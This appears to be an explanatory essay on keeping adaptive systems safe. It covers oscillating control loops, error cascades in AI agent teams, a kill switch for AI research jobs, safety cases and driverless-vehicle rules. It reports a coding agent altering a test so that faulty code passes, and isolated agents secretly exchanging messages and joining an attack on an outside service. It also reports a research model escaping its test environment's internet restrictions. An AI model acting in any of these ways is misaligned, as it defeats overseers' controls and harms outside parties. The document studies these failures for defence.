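Suppose a warehouse has 40 robots in two zones. Each zone has a program that is meant to keep 20 robots there. Once a minute, it checks the number and sends any surplus to the other zone or fetches any missing robots from it. One morning, zone A has 30 robots and zone B has 10.

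| Check | Robots in A | Robots in B | A's program | B's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | Sends 10 | Fetches 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | Fetches 10 | Sends 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | Sends 10 | Fetches 10 |

Either program alone would have balanced the zones in one step, but together they move 20 robots when only 10 were needed. The surplus therefore switches zones every minute, and the robots keep driving back and forth. If *d* is the surplus in zone A and each program corrects a fraction *k* of it, the surplus after the next check is (1 − 2*k*)*d*. With *k* = 1 this is −*d*, so the surplus changes zones but never shrinks.

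There are several known remedies:

- Each program can make smaller corrections. With *k* = 0.5, the zones are balanced after one check.
- One program can control all transfers, so that only one loop acts on the number of robots.
- One program can act much more slowly than the other, so that the faster one has finished before the slower one checks.
- Both programs can wait until the robots already on their way have arrived.

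Smaller or slower corrections also delay the response to a real shortage, and putting a single program in charge creates a single point of failure. The right settings depend on details that can change. If the programs use counts that are one minute old, correcting half the surplus is too much, and the zones swing between 30 and 10 again. Correcting a tenth would still work, but would take several minutes to remove most of the imbalance.

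All these remedies require somebody to know that both loops exist. That is a reasonable expectation inside one warehouse, where the engineers can simulate the programs together before installing them. It is much harder to meet when the loops belong to different companies, such as two robotaxi fleets that both send their cars away from the same traffic jam.

Adaptation can also harm the whole system without causing oscillation. In *Emergence-as-Code as a Foundation for Reliable Self-Governance*, Krasnovsky (2026) studied a *circuit breaker*, which stops a program from calling a service that seems to be failing and returns a substitute answer, in a sample application for a veterinary clinic. Two copies of a gateway program fetched pet owners' details from one service and their visit history from another. On one copy, which handled 1% of requests, the breaker stayed open, blocking calls to the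 history service after that service had recovered.

Every service then looked healthy and every request appeared to succeed. But 60 of every 6,000 answers contained no history, so only 99% of answers were complete, against a target of 99.5%. Users who needed only the owner's details were unaffected. Krasnovsky's tool compared the breaker's counts with records of individual requests. It identified the affected connection in all 20 runs with an open breaker and raised no false alarms in 20 runs without one. When the evidence was ambiguous, it gave no figure. With records of only 1% of requests, however, it could not identify the connection in any run. The experiment also covered a single breaker with steady traffic, which is far simpler than two loops reacting to each other.

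### Errors that spread among AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Companies increasingly run them in teams, where each agent adapts to what the others write and can therefore build on another agent's mistake.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a data source, in teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, it eventually reached every agent, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the others' work. How far the error spread depended heavily on where it began. In one framework, an error that began with the supervising agent reached the whole team, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of it.

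Their model resembles epidemic models. An error spreads at first if *β* × *ρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the chance that one agent's message passes the error on, *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads messages from the same number of other agents, *ρ* is that number. With *β* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.3, an error spreads when each agent reads messages from four others (0.4 > 0.3) but dies out when each reads from two (0.2 < 0.3). In the experiments *δ* was at most 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error on their own. However, the planted notice was part of the first agent's basic instructions, and an ordinary mistake in conversation would probably carry less authority.

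Xie and colleagues then put a checking program between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, blocks those that contradict what it has already confirmed, and labels the uncertain ones or looks for evidence. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that more rounds of debate between agents do not necessarily improve recovery, and that early agreement on a wrong answer often lasts to the end. It suggests having an agent reconsider the question independently instead. Simple warning rules caught most of the failures, but only by raising an alarm in nearly every debate.

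Rollback also becomes less effective once an error has spread. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, gives a hypothetical example in which one coding agent changes a billing program so that it wrongly leaves out the last day of each period. A second agent is adding a function that counts the days. Its test fails against the faulty code, so the agent makes the test pass by leaving out the last day too. Undoing the first change no longer repairs the program, because the new function still counts 30 days in March.

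Russo examined 33,105 changes by coding agents in 2,731 public software projects and counted how many were open at the same time and touched the same files. In 13 busy projects, which contained 42.5% of the changes, Russo's model predicts that faults would keep spreading if they crossed as few as one in twenty of these overlaps. Nobody has measured how often faults cross them, so the result shows only where cascades could happen.

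Agents can also create connections that nobody designed. Russo describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on an outside service.

An operator that cannot rely on agents to correct themselves needs a way to stop them. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions on its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as it should have. Staff were confused about whether to stop the run, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

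OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes the system the company has since built to stop such jobs. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in this software because the code of individual jobs varies too much and changes too often to be relied on for it. After a stop order, output ends within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose permission to continue.

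The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they do not include the time that people or monitors take to decide, which was part of the delay in September. Stopping a job also does not undo what its agents have already sent or changed, and other agents may have built on it by then. Cutting off every job when the control system fails is sensible for research, where a halt wastes only time and money, but it would be dangerous for agents running something people depend on, such as a hospital's equipment.

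According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is similar to chaos engineering, and here too the test itself could cause harm if a model succeeded and nobody stopped it in time.

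## Assuring a system that keeps changing

A test of a robot's brakes or an AI model's containment gives evidence about one version of the system. A company that updates its software every few weeks has to explain why that evidence still justifies running the system. Companies usually do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

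### A safety case for a delivery robot

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems for a British defence laboratory. A safety case consists of *claims* about the system, factual *evidence*, and *arguments* that explain why the evidence supports the claims. An *assumption* is a claim accepted without justification, and a *defeater* is a reason why a claim might not hold.

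Suppose a company wants to run 50 delivery robots on a town's pavements at 1.5 metres a second, about walking pace. A robot covers 0.6 metres before its brakes respond and another 0.75 metres while braking, so it needs 1.35 metres to stop. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | In the robot's safety case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robots are acceptably safe for deliveries on the town's pavements |
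| Sub-claim | A robot detects a person in its path too late to stop in at most one encounter in 10,000 |
| Argument | A robot can stop if it detects a person at least 1.35 metres ahead, so recorded detection distances show how often it could not have stopped |
| Evidence | Brake tests, and 30,000 encounters in supervised trials without a late detection |
| Assumption | The pavement is not icy |
| Defeater | Everyone in the trials was an adult, and the robot may detect toddlers later |

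A run of 30,000 encounters without a late detection is just enough to support the sub-claim with 95% confidence. The defeater gives a reason to doubt that the trials support the sub-claim, but does not show that the sub-claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues call this an *undercutting* defeater. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log full of late detections.

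The company could answer the defeater by running trials with child-sized dummies. It could also keep the robots on a business park where children rarely go, but it would then have to narrow the top claim. A complete safety case would need many more branches for hazards such as road crossings, battery fires and robots that block wheelchairs.

### Seven kinds of defeater

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to notice what supports it. To counter this bias, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched 20 years of literature for safety arguments that included defeaters, added arguments from their own work on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories. The examples below are theirs.

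| Category | Example for a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Engineers infer from two one-minute flights that the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Context | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The tests that set the wind limit did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the only transmitter |
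| Adversary | Somebody jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

The robot's trials included no toddlers, which is a problem with the validity of the evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe a real case of the same type, involving a robot arm for catching space debris. Some of the arm's requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but tests with runtime monitors on physical hardware exposed limitations that the simulation had not shown.

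The taxonomy comes from only six safety arguments in ten papers, because companies seldom publish their safety cases. It therefore can't show which defeaters are common or which cause accidents. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers find more problems when they use the list, and they warn that fixed categories could narrow people's thinking. The uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", which reminds reviewers that something may be missing but does not help them find it.

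### How the vehicle standards divide the problem

Four standards cover different reasons a driverless car might hit a cyclist, and each also calls for work after the car is on sale.

| Standard and current edition | Example of a cause it addresses | What it asks for after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | A memory fault corrupts the braking command | Watch for malfunctions in the field, and control servicing and changes |
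| ISO 21448 (2022) | Everything works as designed, but low sun hides the cyclist from the camera | Look for hazardous situations that nobody had identified, and reassess the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | The training images included too few cyclists at dusk | Monitor the AI component, and assess it again after retraining |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Any of these, or a gap between them | Measure whether the claims still hold, and revise the safety case |

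ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including interactions between them. According to ISO (2026), it does not address how well a system performs when working normally. A new edition is in development, and a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which includes change management, opened on 14 October 2026.

ISO 21448 fills part of the gap. It covers safety of the intended functionality, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains as safety from harm that a system's limitations or foreseeable misuse can cause without any malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to components that use AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

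*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for highly automated cars. UL 4600, from a US standards organisation, requires a safety case that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. It also applies to other products that operate without human supervision, so the delivery robot's maker could use it. The scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a company can conform to the standard and still have an unsafe product.

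### The UN rules on automated driving

These standards are generally voluntary, but governments can enforce regulations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The forum adopted two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 suits the European Union, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is meant to work also in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

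Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation does not by itself change any country's law. Before the vote, the law firm Sidley Austin (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) thought the United States would almost certainly not copy it into law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance instead and will accept comments until July 2027.

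Both versions require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and record safety data. They rely on these duties more than on tests with fixed pass marks. Sidley notes that the draft required automated driving not to cause collisions but set no numerical limits. This approach prevents manufacturers from simply designing a car to pass a known test. However, the authority has to judge the manufacturer's own argument, using evidence mostly selected by the manufacturer, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car.

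Work on a second phase has already begun. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the proposals from an October 2026 meeting in Sydney. The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The UK suggested possible requirements for how a car should perform when it expects remote support and gets none. Either rule would have applied to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. The Commission also wants reviews of a vehicle's approval to use findings from the road, so that the approval would not rest only on what the authority knew at the start.

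### An indicator that can defeat a claim

Under UL 4600, a *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold that tests whether a claim in the safety case is still true. The robots' sub-claim allows one late detection in 10,000 encounters. If each of the 50 robots meets 40 people a day, the fleet has 60,000 encounters in a 30-day month, so the sub-claim allows an average of six late detections a month.

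The company sets the alarm threshold at 13 late detections a month. If the true average is six and late detections occur independently, the fleet will have 13 or more in fewer than one month in 100. A threshold of seven would be too low, because chance alone would often produce that many.

The supervised trials took place in summer. In November, when many deliveries happen after dark, the robots record 17 late detections. If the sub-claim were true, that many would occur by chance in only about two months out of 10,000, so the result is a rebutting defeater. Nobody has been hurt, but the company can no longer use the sub-claim to argue that the robots are acceptably safe.

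The company could stop deliveries after dark or slow the robots down. At one metre a second, a robot needs 0.73 metres to stop. If the robots detected 15 of the 17 people at more than that distance, only two detections would have been late at the lower speed. The company can then put a speed limit for darkness into the safety case and use December's figures to check whether the limit works.

The indicator has two weaknesses. A robot cannot log a person it never detects, so the company also needs to review a random sample of video or count the bumps that contact sensors register. The threshold is slow to reveal small changes. If the true average rose from six to nine a month, the fleet would reach 13 in only about one month in eight.

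Late detections are a *leading* indicator because they can warn of danger before anyone is hurt. Injuries are a *lagging* indicator. The Commission told the Sydney meeting about a test of two leading indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The test shows that both measurements help identify danger, but not that a fleet that does better on them will have fewer crashes later.

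### Approving an update

The company could also respond to its bad November by giving the robots new detection software. An engineer then has to find every claim whose evidence came from the old version. The brake tests are still valid if the brakes and the software's response time have not changed, but the 30,000 trial encounters no longer are, because they measured the old software.

Replaying the recorded camera images through the new software is much cheaper than repeating the trials. Replay works for detection software because the images do not depend on which software analyses them. It works less well for software that steers, because a different decision would have taken the robot somewhere else, where the camera would have recorded different images. For a steering update, the company needs a simulator or new trials, followed by a staged release.

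Learned components make it harder to tell what an update has affected. Engineers who correct one function in an ordinary program can often show that the rest is unchanged, but retraining a model can alter its behaviour on any input, including inputs it used to handle well. Some cars now use a single model for the whole driving task, which leaves few separate parts to assess. Japan told the Sydney meeting that such models make it difficult to see how the car reached a decision or to find the root cause of an accident.

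UN Regulation 156 already requires vehicle manufacturers to determine whether a software update affects anything that an authority has approved and, if so, to seek approval for the change. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) lists a UN notice of June 2026 that proposed amendments to the regulation. In May, the group behind the automated driving rules still had "system updates and thresholds" on its list of further work, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A low threshold for requiring approval would delay urgent corrections, while a high one would let a manufacturer gradually turn the approved car into a different one.

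Aviation regulators are more cautious about learned components. Under conventional aviation software standards, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which is impossible for a model whose behaviour comes from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance adds checks on the training data and on how well the model handles new data, but it covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes these models from those that keep learning in use.

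Driverless car companies usually freeze their models before release, as aviation companies do, so the main difference is the pace of change. A US car company can retrain a model and send it to its fleet within weeks without asking a regulator first, while a significant change to an airliner's software needs approval. The aviation approach keeps existing evidence valid for longer but delays improvements.

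### Certifying the ability to handle surprises

An examiner cannot directly test how a company handles events that nobody foresaw, because the examiner must think of an event to test it. But the examiner can run unannounced exercises that surprise the company. If the robots' operator passed 20 exercises chosen at random from the examiner's list, the examiner could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in seven exercises of that type. This supports a modest claim about the operator's staff and procedures, but does not cover events that the examiner also could not imagine.

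In *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021) observed that engineers had no integrated method for assuring resilience comparable to those for assuring safety. They proposed a model that engineers would build during design and update continuously from operating data.

Maple, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *CyRes*, suggest what an authority could measure. They write about cyberattacks on connected cars, but much of their reasoning applies to other failures. They accept conventional design methods for parts that engineers can fully understand. For the rest, they want designers to equip the system before launch so that operators can monitor, understand and adapt it. An authority would then assess how likely the operator is to detect and understand a threat, how quickly the operator can respond, and how fast the threat spreads.

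The operator succeeds if it can detect, understand and respond to a problem before catastrophe occurs. Suppose a faulty map sends the delivery robots towards a busy road, which they will reach in 40 minutes. If the company needs 10 minutes to detect the problem, 20 to understand it and 15 to send a correction, it will be five minutes too late. It could succeed by ordering every robot to stop as soon as it detected the problem, because stopping on the pavement is a safe state for a delivery robot.

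Even a fast response may be too slow if a failure spreads instantly. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers crashed soon after receiving it. Maple and colleagues therefore also propose deliberate differences between vehicles, so that one attack or fault does not disable all of them at once. But if the company ran four versions of its detection software, its safety case might need up to four times as much trial evidence, and the versions could still fail on the same difficult inputs.

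Their performance measure can also understate a serious failure because it averages performance over all vehicles. If one robot in a fleet of 50 stopped working and blocked the gate of a fire station, the average would fall only to 98%. Maple and colleagues concede that complete resilience is unrealistic for autonomous vehicles, and aim to reduce the remaining risk to a level that insurance can cover and the public will accept.

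### Whether monitoring excuses an unfinished product

A company could use a promise to monitor and recover as an excuse to release a product with too little testing, let the public discover its faults, and describe the repairs as resilience. The company would save the cost of testing while pedestrians carried the risk. Some of Waymo's violations involving school buses happened after the company had updated its software, which shows why a promise of updates is not enough.

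Supporters can reply that testing will never find every problem, so a company that does not plan for surprises is more dangerous than one that does. They can also point out that the UN rules require both a safety case before release and monitoring afterwards, so manufacturers cannot substitute one for the other.

How well monitoring protects people depends largely on whether it detects near misses or only injuries. Suppose the robots have an undiscovered fault that injures someone once in a million encounters. With 2,000 encounters a day, the fleet will injure one person about every 500 days. A company that needs three injuries to see a pattern will take about four years to see it. If the fault also causes 100 near misses for every injury, a company that tracks near misses will see three in about 15 days, with only a 3% chance that anyone is injured in that time.

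Monitoring is a reasonable part of a safety case when a fault produces harmless warning signs and the company can act on them in time. If the first sign of a fault is likely to be an injury, monitoring offers little protection to the first victim. An authority could ask the company to show before release which warning signs it expects, how soon it would notice them and what it would do. It could also refuse to accept monitoring as the answer to a hazard that the company knows about and could remove.

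### Whether safety cases make systems safer

The best-known evidence comes from the failed safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review found in 2009 that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. Gohar and colleagues list almost the same mistake as a logical fallacy, with the example of a drone whose last 100 flights went well. They also cite the review in warning that a flawed safety case can make people overconfident.

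Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, and recommended better, shorter safety cases. That conclusion is plausible, but it was made with hindsight. The UK still requires a safety case for its military aircraft under *RA1205 Issue 8*, which also applies to those responsible for modifying an aircraft.

The North Sea oil industry provides some evidence in favour of safety cases. After an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations. Serious oil and gas leaks became less common over the following two decades. But the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and working practices, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

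Leveson's 2011 review found that most papers gave opinions or explained how to write a safety case, without testing whether safety cases work. She also worried that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence, and recommended that they look for ways it could be unsafe. Defeaters are partly an answer to this criticism, but there is also little evidence for them.

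Researchers could test part of the method cheaply by giving two groups of engineers the same design with hidden flaws. One group would write a safety case with defeaters, the other would do an ordinary hazard analysis, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found. The experiment would not show whether a company under pressure to launch would act on what its engineers found.
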